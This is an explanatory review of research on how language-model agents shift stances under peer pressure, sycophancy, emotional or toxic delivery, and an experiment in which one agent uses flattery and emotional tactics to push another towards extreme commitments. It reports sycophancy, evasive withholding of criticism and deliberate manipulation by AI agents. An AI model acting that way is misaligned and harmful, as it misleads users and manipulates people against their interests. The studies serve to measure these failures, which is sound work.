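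It's hard to stop a model from adopting its peers' errors without also stopping it from accepting their corrections. Hao and colleagues instructed agents not to change their answer merely because others had chosen differently. Among the agents most likely to change, the instruction reduced both harmful and beneficial adoption, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A target model that never changed its answer would resist a provocative agent, but it would also ignore a peer who was right.

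### Whether reasons persuade

The 487 pairs that moved only when the prompt included reasoning look like cases of persuasion, but they could also have moved because a message with reasoning is longer and looks more authoritative. To test this, Hao and colleagues had one peer give the same wrong answer in four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

| What the peer's message contained | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
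|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that does not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text was padding, such as a remark that the option "fits the overall context of the question". Compared with a bare claim that the option was correct, padding raised adoption by 13 points for GPT-4o, lowered it by 12 points for DeepSeek and made little difference for Qwen. GPT-4o therefore apparently responds to text that only resembles an argument. Specific arguments were more effective than padding for all three models. This is better evidence that content matters, but it is not conclusive because the specific arguments were also about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer.

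The high percentages come from 500 cases that Hao and colleagues took from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of abandoning a correct answer after reading its peers' reasoning, so they don't describe ordinary debates. The prompt told the model that it had earlier given the correct answer, but in 193 cases GPT-4o had actually given the same wrong answer that the peer now offered. In another set of 14,055 cases, GPT-4o and Qwen had both answered correctly, and then three anonymous peers gave the same wrong answer while one gave the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in only 5.05% of these cases and Qwen in 2.91%. Models therefore yield much more often on questions where they are already close to an error than on questions they usually get right.

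### From exam questions to opinions

All of these questions had a correct answer, so applying the results to opinions is an inference. A model can rework a calculation and find a mistake, but it has no similar way to check whether cities should ban cars. Its opinions might therefore be easier to move, because the peers' views are the only new information. Or they might be harder to move, if training has given the model a standard answer to political questions.

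Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, studied opinions directly, though with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. They gave agents national personas and put them in groups of five to discuss survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Even in groups that started out unanimous, 29% of agents gave a different private answer after a debate. Across all debates, 15.59% of the final answers matched neither the agent's original opinion nor anything anyone had said. Neither result fits an account of one agent simply persuading another. Instability could explain much of both, but the study had no condition in which agents answered twice without a discussion, so we can't tell how much.

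Some agents changed their opinion before anyone else had spoken. The agent that opened the discussion had been told only who the other participants were, and it departed from its private answer more often when the group's private opinions were more diverse. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as conformity to perceived peer pressure. But the model's answers may also be unstable on questions that divide the personas, which would produce the same pattern.

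Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) varied the share of peers who disagreed with an agent. Opinions were stable under low pressure and then shifted sharply at a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its opinion when only a minority disagreed. To interpret this difference, we need to know how often each model changes its answer without peers, since a model with unstable answers would also seem easy to move.

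### Sycophancy

According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) established that models trained to follow instructions systematically match users' beliefs at the expense of truth. The same paper reports that Hong and colleagues (2025) later studied longer conversations and found that alignment tuning, the training meant to make a model behave as people want, amplified sycophancy over several turns, while larger models were less sycophantic.

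A test with factual questions also has to allow for ordinary mistakes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) gives a model a user's incorrect opinion and counts how often the model agrees with it, answers correctly, or makes an independent error, meaning a different wrong answer. The paper also compares users who only state an opinion with users who claim expertise. If claimed expertise increases agreement, the model may be treating the opinion as evidence, which is more reasonable than agreeing to please.

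*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tests opinions by having a model discuss the same question with three simulated users, one neutral, one who agrees with a position and one who disagrees. The paper counts a verdict that stays the same with all three as the model's own opinion bias, and a verdict that follows the user as sycophantic drift. In the car example, a target that supports a ban whoever it talks to probably favoured one already, whereas a target that supports it only with the ban's supporters has adapted to them. How angry or upset the interlocutor sounds is a separate variable.

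Comparing users on opposite sides cannot separate sycophancy from persuasion if the users also give arguments, because a model that is open to good arguments would also follow whichever side made them. Kaur (2025) studies what she calls argument-driven sycophancy in *Echoes of Agreement*. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* reports that she found prompts containing arguments reliably made models mirror the stance, and that stronger arguments had a stronger effect, but persuasion would produce the same pattern. A study could test for the difference by presenting the same argument once as the user's own view and once as a text that the user rejects. A sycophantic model would be moved mainly when the argument is presented as the user's view.

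### Persuasion, or a pull towards agreement

The strongest claim for persuasion comes from simulated debates between agents. Cau and Pansanella (2025) conclude in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* that populations of agents converge through "a structured and asymmetric persuasion process". The study's first preprint, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), instead named agreeableness and sycophancy as two main characteristics of the agents.

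In these debates, 140 agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The agents were copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each started with an assigned opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In every encounter, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other replied that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. If the listener accepted, the program moved the listener's opinion one point towards the speaker's.

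A fuller manuscript of the study, by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, reports averages over ten runs and compares them with a simulation in which opinions move at random. The random version did not converge, while the language-model agents did. The probability of acceptance increased with

$$\Delta x = x_{\text{speaker}} - x_{\text{listener}}$$

so agents were more willing to move up the scale, towards agreement with the statement, than down it. An agent that only wanted to please the speaker should accept a speaker three points below it as readily as one three points above. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence against indiscriminate sycophancy.

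These debates are much weaker evidence for persuasion. They had no condition in which agents saw one another's positions without arguments, so they don't show that the arguments caused the changes in stance. The published study also found that logical fallacies significantly influenced the agents, which resembles GPT-4o's response to padding. And an agent that answered "accept" was stating agreement with a message. The program turned that answer into a change of stance by rule, without asking the agent again what it thought about the ship.

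Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, describe the same asymmetry differently, as agreement drift, a greater tendency to move towards endorsing the statement under discussion than towards rejecting it. They distinguish it from sycophancy because it depends on the position rather than on who holds it. In networks of 100 Llama 3.1 agents split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement, opinions usually converged on agreement within 20 to 40 rounds, but not in a network where agents were linked almost exclusively to others on their own side. Disagreement also remained dominant when 70% or 90% of agents began by strongly disagreeing.

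In the first version of the paper, the researchers ran each setting only once. They repeated the runs for a revised version, but acknowledge that the debate rules may contribute to the result. For instance, a rejection automatically pushes the listener's opinion further from the speaker's, and the researchers did not test the debate without this rule.

The direction of the drift is also ambiguous, because the 2026 debates used only the statement that the ship is still the same. Moving up the scale could reflect a habit of agreeing or a view about ships. The 2025 manuscript also used the statement that the ship is different. Its Mistral agents came to agree with both statements, in separate runs, which suggests a habit of agreeing. Its Llama agents came to agree that the ship was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different. These answers are consistent, so the Llama agents may have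 been drawn towards the view that the ship is the same.

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found that two agents in conversation typically converged on an opinion that depended on the topic and was often close to the answer the model gave when the prompt assigned it no opinion. One model, DolphinMixtral, still gave positive answers when the wording of a statement was reversed. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a group's consensus depended strongly on the subject and on built-in biases, and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. However, they scored opinions using sentiment analysis, so they may have partly measured tone.

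A model's own leaning could easily look like the influence of a provocative agent. If a model tends to favour restrictions on cars, a moderate target might drift towards a ban during any conversation about traffic, even one with a polite opponent of the ban. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compares how far agents lose the stance their persona assigned them with and without discussion, and treats the difference as the social part of the drift. It also includes statements worded in opposite directions, so an agent that agrees equally with "Cities should ban private cars" and "Cities should not ban private cars" scores 0 instead of counting as a supporter. The social part is still a net figure, like the 9.87 points in Hao and colleagues' data, and it could be close to zero even if discussion moved many agents in opposite directions.

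## Whether hostile or emotional delivery moves positions

The post about cars contains an insult and no argument, but many angry messages contain both, and either part could change a target's answer. To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment has to vary it while keeping the argument the same, and few of the available studies do this.

### Tone without an argument

The clearest tests use questions with correct answers. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, gave 353 spoken tasks to eight models that take speech as input. A language model had rewritten each task to make the user sound frustrated and impatient, without adding insults, threats or new facts. The frustrated wording changed accuracy by −3.9 to +2.6 percentage points, too little to count as a change in any model's behaviour by the study's criteria.

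Luo and colleagues also asked the models whether each speaker sounded neutral or frustrated, because an unchanged answer is informative only if the model noticed the emotion. The models answered "frustrated" 41 to 75 percentage points more often when the wording was frustrated. When only the voice was frustrated, they gave that answer for at most 3.1% of clips, so their steady accuracy in that condition may mean only that they missed the emotion.

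Rudeness also has small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts led to less accurate answers than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of Gemini's were. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that rude prompts sometimes led to slightly more accurate answers than polite ones.

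A model has more latitude to change its answer when the task requires judgment. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a model to interpret the statistics from a study, and in one condition told it to be "as brutally critical as possible". The tone shifted in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the data. The conclusions changed much more selectively. The model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 97% of reports and misjudged a study too small to settle the question in 70%, but it never misjudged a result that had an obvious alternative explanation. However, the instruction told the model to look for flaws, which changed the task as well as the tone.

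### Emotional and rational appeals about an incinerator

In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a community discussing whether to build a waste incinerator. GPT-4o played thirty residents. The prompt assigned each a starting position from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection), with ten residents at 1, ten at 4 and ten at 7.

In four conditions, the residents repeatedly heard a newcomer make statements that the researchers had written. The newcomer either opposed the plant on environmental grounds or supported it on economic grounds, and used either facts and logic or appeals to fear, empathy and moral concern. In three comparison conditions, the residents met no one, talked among themselves without the newcomer, or heard the emotional statements supporting the plant outside the community. Each condition had ten runs.

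For resident *i*, let $p_i$ be the assigned position, $s_i$ the final position and $t_i$ the resident's trust in the newcomer, from 1 to 7. The study's two main measures are

$$\text{departure} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_i |s_i - p_i| \qquad\qquad \text{low-trust shift rate} = \frac{100}{30}\,\#\{i : |s_i - p_i| \ge 1 \text{ and } t_i \le 3\}$$

where # means the number of residents who meet both conditions. A resident who goes from 7 to 6 and rates the newcomer 3 adds 1 to the sum for departure and counts as one low-trust shift. A third measure, direction, is the average final position of the ten neutral residents minus 4, so a positive value means that they moved towards the environmental side.

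| Condition | Mean departure | Direction of neutral residents | Low-trust shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.84 | +0.69 | 1.0% |
| Ordinary conversation | 0.97 | +0.66 | 4.0% |
| Emotional economic appeal, heard in isolation | 0.66 | +0.42 | 7.0% |
| Rational economic appeal | 0.91 | +0.28 | 3.7% |
| Emotional economic appeal | 1.11 | +0.19 | 17.3% |
| Rational environmental appeal | 1.30 | +1.70 | 0.0% |
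| Emotional environmental appeal | 1.20 | +1.32 | 4.3% |

Departure from the position given in the prompt was higher with emotional delivery than without it for the economic appeal (1.11 against 0.91) but lower for the environmental one (1.20 against 1.30), so emotional delivery had no general advantage. Both differences are small compared with the departure of 0.84 among residents who met no one. That figure is high because the study measures departure from the prompt, not from an earlier answer. GPT-4o also leaned towards the environmental side on its own, and the neutral residents ended up there in every condition.

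An effective appeal can lower the departure score if it pushes against this lean. For example, the rational economic appeal produced less departure than ordinary conversation (0.91 versus 0.97), although it left the neutral residents 0.38 points closer to the economic side.

The direction in which residents moved is a better measure of each appeal's effect. Compared with ordinary conversation, the environmental appeal moved neutral residents 1.04 points towards its side when it was rational and 0.66 when it was emotional. The economic appeal moved them 0.38 points towards its side when rational and 0.47 when emotional, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked residents to choose one of the three groups, 12 of 30 changed group under the rational environmental appeal and 6 under the emotional one. With the economic appeal, more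 residents changed group under the emotional version (7) than the rational one (2).

These comparisons still don't isolate tone, because the newcomer's arguments changed along with the delivery. Language models rated the emotional statements 4.31 for emotional pressure and 1.36 for informational detail, compared with 1.29 and 2.74 for the rational ones. The emotional environmental appeal may have done worse because it contained fewer facts.

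The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of appeal. In separate interviews with one group of thirty residents for each model and appeal, Llama-3.1-8B departed by 1.95 to 2.00 points under all four appeals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 0.13 to 0.20. Llama's large departures could be mostly instability, since a Llama model in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) changed its stance most often when nobody used a persuasion tactic on it. For the GPT and Mistral models in the same study, appeals to authority and evidence were more effective than urgency, but logical appeals were also relatively weak, so the weakness of urgency doesn't show that reasoning works better.

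### A small concession to a distrusted speaker

The emotional economic appeal stands out for its rate of low-trust shifts, which was 17.3%, or about five residents per run, compared with about one under the rational version. The difference is statistically significant, although the emotional appeal's rate varied widely between runs (standard deviation 11.2 points). Emotional pressure may move agents even when they distrust the person applying it.

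The separate GPT-4o interviews suggest that the emotional economic appeal produced more low-trust shifts because more residents distrusted the speaker, not because more of them changed position. Under that appeal, 20 of the 30 residents changed position by at least a point, 19 reported low trust, and 11 did both, compared with about 13 expected if trust and movement were unrelated (20 × 19 / 30). Under the rational environmental appeal, 20 residents also changed position, but none reported low trust, so there were no low-trust shifts.

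Eight of the eleven were environmental advocates who moved from 7 to 6, rated the newcomer 3 and acknowledged an economic concern. One of them, Chelsea Warnes, called the newcomer's worries about economic survival "valid and important" but objected to "the confrontational tone and lack of a proposed balanced solution". She still put environmental protection first.

Zhang and colleagues call this selective stance accommodation. To qualify, an agent that starts on the opposing side must move at least one point towards the appeal, stay on its own side of 4, and explicitly acknowledge a concern that the appeal raised. A ninth advocate also went from 7 to 6, but he did not qualify because he mentioned no economic concern. In the car example, a target would qualify if it softened its opposition to a ban because road deaths matter, but still opposed it. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer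 conversations, similarly distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim.

A score of absolute movement hides all of this. Another resident, Alice Sanchez, started at 1 as a supporter of economic growth, heard the emotional case for economic growth, and ended at 3. The absolute score counts her change as twice as large as Chelsea's, although she moved away from the appeal. A signed score avoids the problem:

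$$d_i = c\,(s_i - p_i)$$

where *c* is +1 for an environmental appeal and −1 for an economic one. Chelsea's score is −1 × (6 − 7) = +1, and Alice's is −1 × (3 − 1) = −2. Of the 20 residents who changed position under this appeal, nine moved towards it and eleven moved away. All ten supporters of economic growth were among the eleven. They had started at the end of the scale, so they could only move away from the view the newcomer was defending.

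Even the eight accommodating advocates may have moved for reasons other than the appeal. In the runs without contact, residents who started at 1 or 7 moved from those positions by up to about 0.9 points on average, close to the one point the advocates moved. GPT-4o may simply tend to avoid the most extreme answers. That average combines advocates with supporters of growth, so we can't tell how many advocates would have answered 6 anyway. The advocates' explanations are better evidence that they took in the economic message and that its delivery made them trust the newcomer less.

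Whether an agent keeps its side can also depend on how the researcher asks for its position. When residents had to choose a group instead of a number, six environmental advocates moved to the neutral group under the emotional economic appeal.

### Toxic debaters

Two studies of incivility seem to show that hostility persuades. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), two agents take opposite sides of a question, such as whether to ban alcohol, and each tries to convince the other. In some debates, one randomly chosen agent is also told to be toxic. This agent is sarcastic and smug at the mild level, belittles its opponent at the moderate level, and is openly cruel at the heavy level. The debate ends when an agent replies "convinced" or when a moderator, another language model, finds that the two sides agree.

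*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated this with two more models and also recorded which agent won. Debates with a toxic agent were longer for every model, and the toxic agent won more than half of them. Llama refused to produce enough heavily toxic debates, so its figures cover only the mild and moderate levels.

| | Llama 3.1 (405B) | GPT-OSS (120B) | Mistral (24B) |
|---|---|---|---|
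| Arguments per debate, both agents civil | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Arguments per debate, one agent toxic | 11.5–11.8 | 10.9–13.4 | 13.1–20.1 |
| Debates won by the toxic agent | 60–61% | 61–64% | 74–75% |
| Debates won by the agent that spoke first | 68–69% | 66% | 58–62% |

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold don't define a win, but the rules imply that an agent wins when its opponent says it is convinced or comes round to its side. A toxic agent could therefore win either by making its opponent concede more readily or by being less willing to concede itself. An agent instructed to dismiss other people's arguments as idiotic is unlikely to say that one of them has convinced it. If the debate can't end until one agent concedes, it will usually be the civil one.

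The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often agents concede per argument, assuming every debate ends with the loser conceding. In civil debates between Llama agents, which average 9.45 arguments, each agent concedes in half the debates on average, or 5.3 times per 100 arguments. A civil agent facing a toxic opponent concedes in about 61% of debates, but these debates are longer, averaging about 11.65 arguments, so its rate is 5.2 per 100.

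| Concessions per 100 arguments | Llama | GPT-OSS | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent, when both are civil | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| The civil agent, against a toxic opponent | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| The toxic agent | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

By this estimate, toxicity did not make civil agents concede more readily. The civil Llama agents conceded about as often as before, and the civil GPT-OSS and Mistral agents conceded less often. The toxic agents won because their own concession rate fell much further, which would also explain why the debates took longer. The calculation does not account for when in a debate agents concede, and it combines the levels of toxicity, but it shows that the win rates are not evidence that insults persuade.

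The first-mover advantage is another reason not to treat a win as successful persuasion. With Llama and GPT-OSS, speaking first raised an agent's chance of winning more than being toxic did. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the second agent may rely too heavily on the first argument it reads (anchoring) or may agree out of sycophancy, but they tested neither explanation.

They also suggest that more extreme toxicity may be counterproductive for GPT-OSS, because win rates were lower at the moderate and heavy levels. However, the win rates they cite are for the two sides of the question, which add up to 100% at every level, including the level with no toxic agent. These rates measure how often supporters or opponents of a proposition won, not how often the toxic agent did.

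A win is also not evidence that the loser's position changed, since "convinced" in these simulations means only that an agent said it agreed. The debate continues until an agent says this or the moderator finds agreement, and the prompt offers conceding as an alternative to finding another argument. Neither incivility study asks the agents for their opinion outside the debate, so a civil agent could concede to an uncivil one and still give its original answer if asked afterward.

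### The emotional state of the user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on unchanged messages, varying only the information they received about the sender's feelings. The messages were 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly, and another 400 in which people expressed opinions they expected to be unpopular.

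Each model first evaluated a post as the work of an unnamed third party, then received the same post as a message from the user. When given no information about the user's feelings, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments they had made of the third party. Part of this gap may exist because the first prompt explicitly asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post.

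The effect of emotion is easier to isolate because Li and colleagues compared replies with and without a note about the user's recent mood. In the posts about conflicts, mentioning loneliness increased the share of critical judgments that models withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Joy is little reason to soften criticism, yet its effect was fairly large, so some of the increase may come from mentioning any feeling at all. Testing a note with a neutral personal detail, such as a recent house move, would help to separate the effect of particular emotions from that of simply including a note.

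Emotion had a different effect on replies to unpopular opinions. A note about a negative mood generally made a model less likely to move from partial agreement in its independent evaluation to full agreement with the user, or from disagreement to partial agreement. In both cases, the model more often took no position, for instance by comforting the user or restating the opinion. Positive moods tended to increase both full agreement and replies without a position.

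The largest change was in GPT-4o's replies to angry users. Among the opinions it had disagreed with, the share of replies that took no position rose by 63.2 percentage points. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 opinions, so the increase amounts to about 24 replies. Li and colleagues call such replies evasive sycophancy because the model withholds criticism it would otherwise give. The model doesn't adopt the user's stance in these replies, but a study that counted only lost disagreement couldn't distinguish them from replies in which it does.

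Tone changed much more consistently than stance. The replies became more empathetic in all 49 combinations of model and mood, and hedged significantly more, with phrases such as "I think", in 35 of them. Claude's positions hardly changed when the note about mood was in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model. But when users themselves mentioned their distress earlier in the conversation, the share of criticism of their conduct that Claude withheld rose by 16 points.

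None of these users was hostile to the model. A note that someone has been feeling angry lately may invite sympathy where an insult would not. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) added emotional phrases to prompts and compared how positive the replies were with replies to neutral prompts, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. When people had written the phrases and the model was commenting on an argument, joy scored 0.61 and anger 0.47. This suggests that a friendly agent is more likely to win agreement than an angry one, which may be why some of the influencers in Seckin and colleagues' radicalisation study rely on praise and emotional support.

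## One agent that pushes another towards extremes

In Seckin and colleagues' radicalisation experiment, the influencer gets no instruction to insult the target. In the car example, the influencer would be a friendly agent that learns that the target dislikes traffic and then encourages the target, message after message, to care about little else.

### How the experiment works

Both agents run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The target plays one of 3,309 characters, each with the attributes of one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The attributes include age, job, income, religion, politics and trust in other people. One character, Yolanda Cruz, is a 34-year-old part-time secretary in a large northeastern city who is slightly conservative and thinks you can't be too careful with people.

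The persona does not specify a belief for the influencer to work on, so the two agents first chat until the influencer identifies one. The published examples are mild, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The researchers then ask the target, outside the conversation, for a second belief that is distinct from the first but follows naturally from it. They also show it ten harmless preferences, such as tea over coffee, and ask which one resonates with it least.

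The main conversation lasts 30 turns, and its history excludes this first phase. The influencer works on the belief the target already holds in the resonance condition, and on the harmless preference in the persuasion condition. Each condition has a control in which the influencer discusses the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers give the target a questionnaire, leaving the questions and answers out of the history so that earlier scores can't affect later ones.

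Seckin and colleagues also checked for reconsideration instability. Before the main conversation, they asked each target the same questions nine times, and they describe the answers as fairly consistent. Their measure of consistency is the standard error, which for nine answers is only a third of the standard deviation, *s*:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{9}} = \frac{s}{3}$$

For example, a standard error of 0.2 on a five-point scale would imply a standard deviation of 0.6, so many single answers would differ by a point. Averages over thousands of personas can still reveal a real effect, but a one-point change in a single target would be weak evidence of one.

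### What the questionnaire measures

The questionnaire has six outcomes, which cover feelings, attitudes and what the target claims it would do.

| Outcome | What the target reports | Scale | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much the belief matters to it personally | Five options | Attitudinal |
| Affective polarisation | Warmth towards the belief's supporters minus warmth towards its opponents | Two ratings from 0 to 100 | Affective |
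| Financial commitment | What it would pay each month to support the belief | Dollars, on a logarithmic scale | Stated behaviour |
| Time commitment | Hours a week it would spend thinking, reading or talking about the belief | 0 to 168 | Stated behaviour |
| Violent protest | Whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent | Five options | Stated behaviour |
| War | Whether it would go to war to defend the belief | Five options | Stated behaviour |

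No item directly measures whether the target agrees with the belief. The warmth ratings come closest, since a target that gives supporters 90 and opponents 30 presumably supports the belief itself. The other items measure how intensely the target cares. The protest item is milder than its name suggests, because someone might accept the risk that a protest turns violent and still oppose violence.

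The target only says what it would do, and because it has no money, an offer to pay costs it nothing. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured stated beliefs and behaviour separately and found that they did not fully match. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by as much as 72.7% when the persuader supplied relevant facts and 65.7% when it appealed to empathy, but the commercial models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever technique the persuader used.

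### Amplifying a belief and promoting a new one

Both kinds of influence raised all six outcomes above their controls. Seckin and colleagues plot these effects as curves but do not state their sizes in the text, so only the direction and statistical significance are firm. The effect was weakest for violent protest in the persuasion condition. Willingness to protest at first fell with both the influencer and the control, and a small but significant gap appeared between them only after about ten turns. Under resonance, most outcomes rose sharply in the first few turns and then levelled off or declined, so the target did not become steadily more extreme over the 30 turns.

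To compare resonance with persuasion, Seckin and colleagues calculate a difference in differences for each outcome *i*:

$$\Delta_i = (R_i^U - R_i^C) - (P_i^U - P_i^C)$$

*R* and *P* are the average answers under resonance and persuasion. *U* marks the "unrestricted" influencer, which may choose its own tactics, and *C* marks the control. Suppose under resonance, importance averages 4.6 with the influencer and 4.0 with the control, and under persuasion, it averages 2.3 and 2.0. Then Δ = (4.6 − 4.0) − (2.3 − 2.0) = 0.3, so resonance has the larger effect. In the experiment, Δ was positive for every outcome and grew as the conversation went on.

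Δ was also positive at the start, which Seckin and colleagues attribute to the target's existing preference for the important belief. But that preference raises $R^U$ and $R^C$ equally, so the formula cancels it out. With the invented numbers, a target that has not yet heard from the influencer would score (4.0 − 4.0) − (2.0 − 2.0) = 0. The early positive value needs another explanation. It could reflect a very fast effect, for instance, if the first measurement followed the influencer's opening messages.

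A more serious problem is that the two conditions use different kinds of belief. The important beliefs concern work, money, health and family, whereas the preferences include the colour blue and morning showers. Even someone with a strong preference for violets over roses would have trouble spending ten hours a week on it. Because the researchers ask which statement resonates least, the target may also reject the preference rather than find it unimportant. The appendix gives only one prompt for the unrestricted influencer, which tells it to reinforce its partner's existing beliefs. If Seckin and colleagues used that wording in both conditions, it suited the resonance condition much better.

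A cleaner comparison would hold the statement fixed and vary how well it fits what the target already accepts. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, did this with weather forecasts. They told a small model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast for Boston and asked it to adopt or decline the forecast. They then calculated the probability of adoption from the scores, ℓ, that the model gave to the first piece of each answer:

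$$p_{\text{adopt}}(k) = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_D)$$

Here *k* is the number of peers who accept the forecast, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The threshold is the number of peers at which this probability reaches one half. For a forecast of 22°C, the threshold was substantially higher when the prompt described a heat wave or a cold snap than when it described normal weather. The forecast was the same in each case, so the difference came from what the model had read beforehand.

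This supports the idea that agents need less pressure to accept a message that fits their context. The evidence is only indirect for radicalisation, because a forecast of 22°C really is less credible in a cold snap, and adopting a forecast is different from becoming more extreme about it. The persona also had a very strong effect. Agents with a credulous persona adopted even implausible forecasts when a single peer endorsed them, while those with a sceptical persona never adopted any. The tests used models with only 3 and 7 billion parameters.

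Agreement alone does not always reinforce a position. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello simulated echo chambers in which all the agents started with the same view on a polarising topic, but the agents moved away from that view, often towards liberal positions, according to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. Seckin and colleagues instructed their influencers to push other agents, and tested mostly uncontroversial beliefs, where a model's own leanings may interfere less. Political beliefs might therefore be harder to amplify, at least when they conflict with those leanings.

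### Numbers in the influencer's prompt

The influencer's prompt includes figures for some of the measured outcomes. In all the radicalising conditions, it states that the influencer rates supporters at 100 and opponents at 0, spends 80 hours a week on the belief and would pay $10,000 a month for it. The control prompt gives ratings of 50 for both groups, no hours and no money. Seckin and colleagues included the extreme values to keep the influencer's position constant, but those values are on the same scales as three of the questionnaire's items.

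If the influencer mentions its figures in conversation, the target may copy them or adjust its answers towards them. A control influencer that mentions its zeros would pull the target's answers towards zero. The gap between the two conditions could then partly reflect the different numbers the target read rather than radicalisation. The researchers could check this by repeating the analysis without the conversations that mention these figures.

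Copying can't explain everything, because importance, protest and war also rose, and the prompts contain no figures for them. The control also doesn't seem to have created the gap by making targets less committed, since answers in the control condition stayed fairly flat under resonance.

### Differences between tactics

Seckin and colleagues compared the unrestricted influencer with seven others under resonance, each limited to one tactic. Two tactics are emotional (stirring up feelings and offering support), three are ingratiating (flattery, agreement and encouragement), and the other two are criticising the belief's opponents and making claims without regard to evidence. All the tactics were more effective than the control, but none was best on every outcome.

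The prompts for all seven tactics include an instruction to make the target more extreme. An influencer limited to flattery, for example, must still use it to push the target towards a more extreme position. The similar results may therefore come more from this shared goal than from the particular tactics. The experiment has no friendly control, in which the influencer agrees with or praises the target without trying to push it further. Such a control would show how much of the change comes from warmth and agreement alone.

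Influencers that criticised opponents produced the highest commitments of time and the greatest acceptance of violence, but less affective polarisation than the other tactics. The lower polarisation turned out to be mostly an error. In about 2.5% of all conversations, and 4.3% of those using this tactic, the target unexpectedly felt warmer towards the belief's opponents than its supporters. Seckin and colleagues read a sample of the targets' explanations and found that some agents had confused the two groups. In one conversation, the influencer wrongly concluded that the target believed people's jobs determine their worth. The target rejected this belief and became highly polarised against it, rating its supporters at 0 and its opponents at 98 by turn 20. Once the researchers removed the unexpected cases, the tactic produced about as much polarisation as the unrestricted influencer.

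### Broken character and a second model

Sometimes the target stopped playing its character and said that it was an AI without feelings, time or money. This happened in almost no answers in the early turns, but in 6% to 8% by the end of the resonance conversations. Removing these answers did not change the overall pattern. Seckin and colleagues suggest that the target's beliefs may have become extreme enough to trigger its safety training. The target may instead follow its persona less closely as the conversation grows longer. The question about war was particularly sensitive, and a different wording changed the results, probably because it prompted more of these replies.

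Seckin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, another small open model, testing only the unrestricted influencer and the control. Both kinds of influence worked again, and resonance was again stronger. The paper's discussion mentions two additional models, but the appendix presents results only for Qwen3-8B. The finding is therefore based on two models of about 8 billion parameters each, which may be much easier to influence than the largest current models.

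### Whether spillover rules out sycophancy

Seckin and colleagues recognise that higher scores might come from sycophancy or from a general drift towards larger numbers. They argue that if the influencer has strengthened a real system of beliefs, the change should spread to related beliefs but not to unrelated ones. After resonance, they therefore also gave the questionnaire about the related belief that the target had supplied and about the harmless preference that resonated with it least. Scores for the related belief rose along with those for the original one, while scores for the preference stayed low.

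This is good evidence against a general drift, which should have raised the scores for all three statements. It is much weaker evidence against sycophancy, because the related beliefs are often close to restatements. One target's original belief was "Satisfying jobs make a big difference to overall well-being", and its related belief was "Meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness." A target that wants to please an influencer obsessed with satisfying jobs would naturally give high scores to both. It would have no reason to raise its score for violets, which the influencer never mentioned. (Some pairs are less alike. The target that valued retirement supplied a belief about quiet evenings and family routine.)

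| Explanation | Answers about the related belief | Answers about the trivial preference |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers drift upwards | Rise | Rise |
| Sycophancy towards the influencer | Rise | Stay low |
| Consistent role-play | Rise | Stay low |
| A stronger belief | Rise | Stay low |

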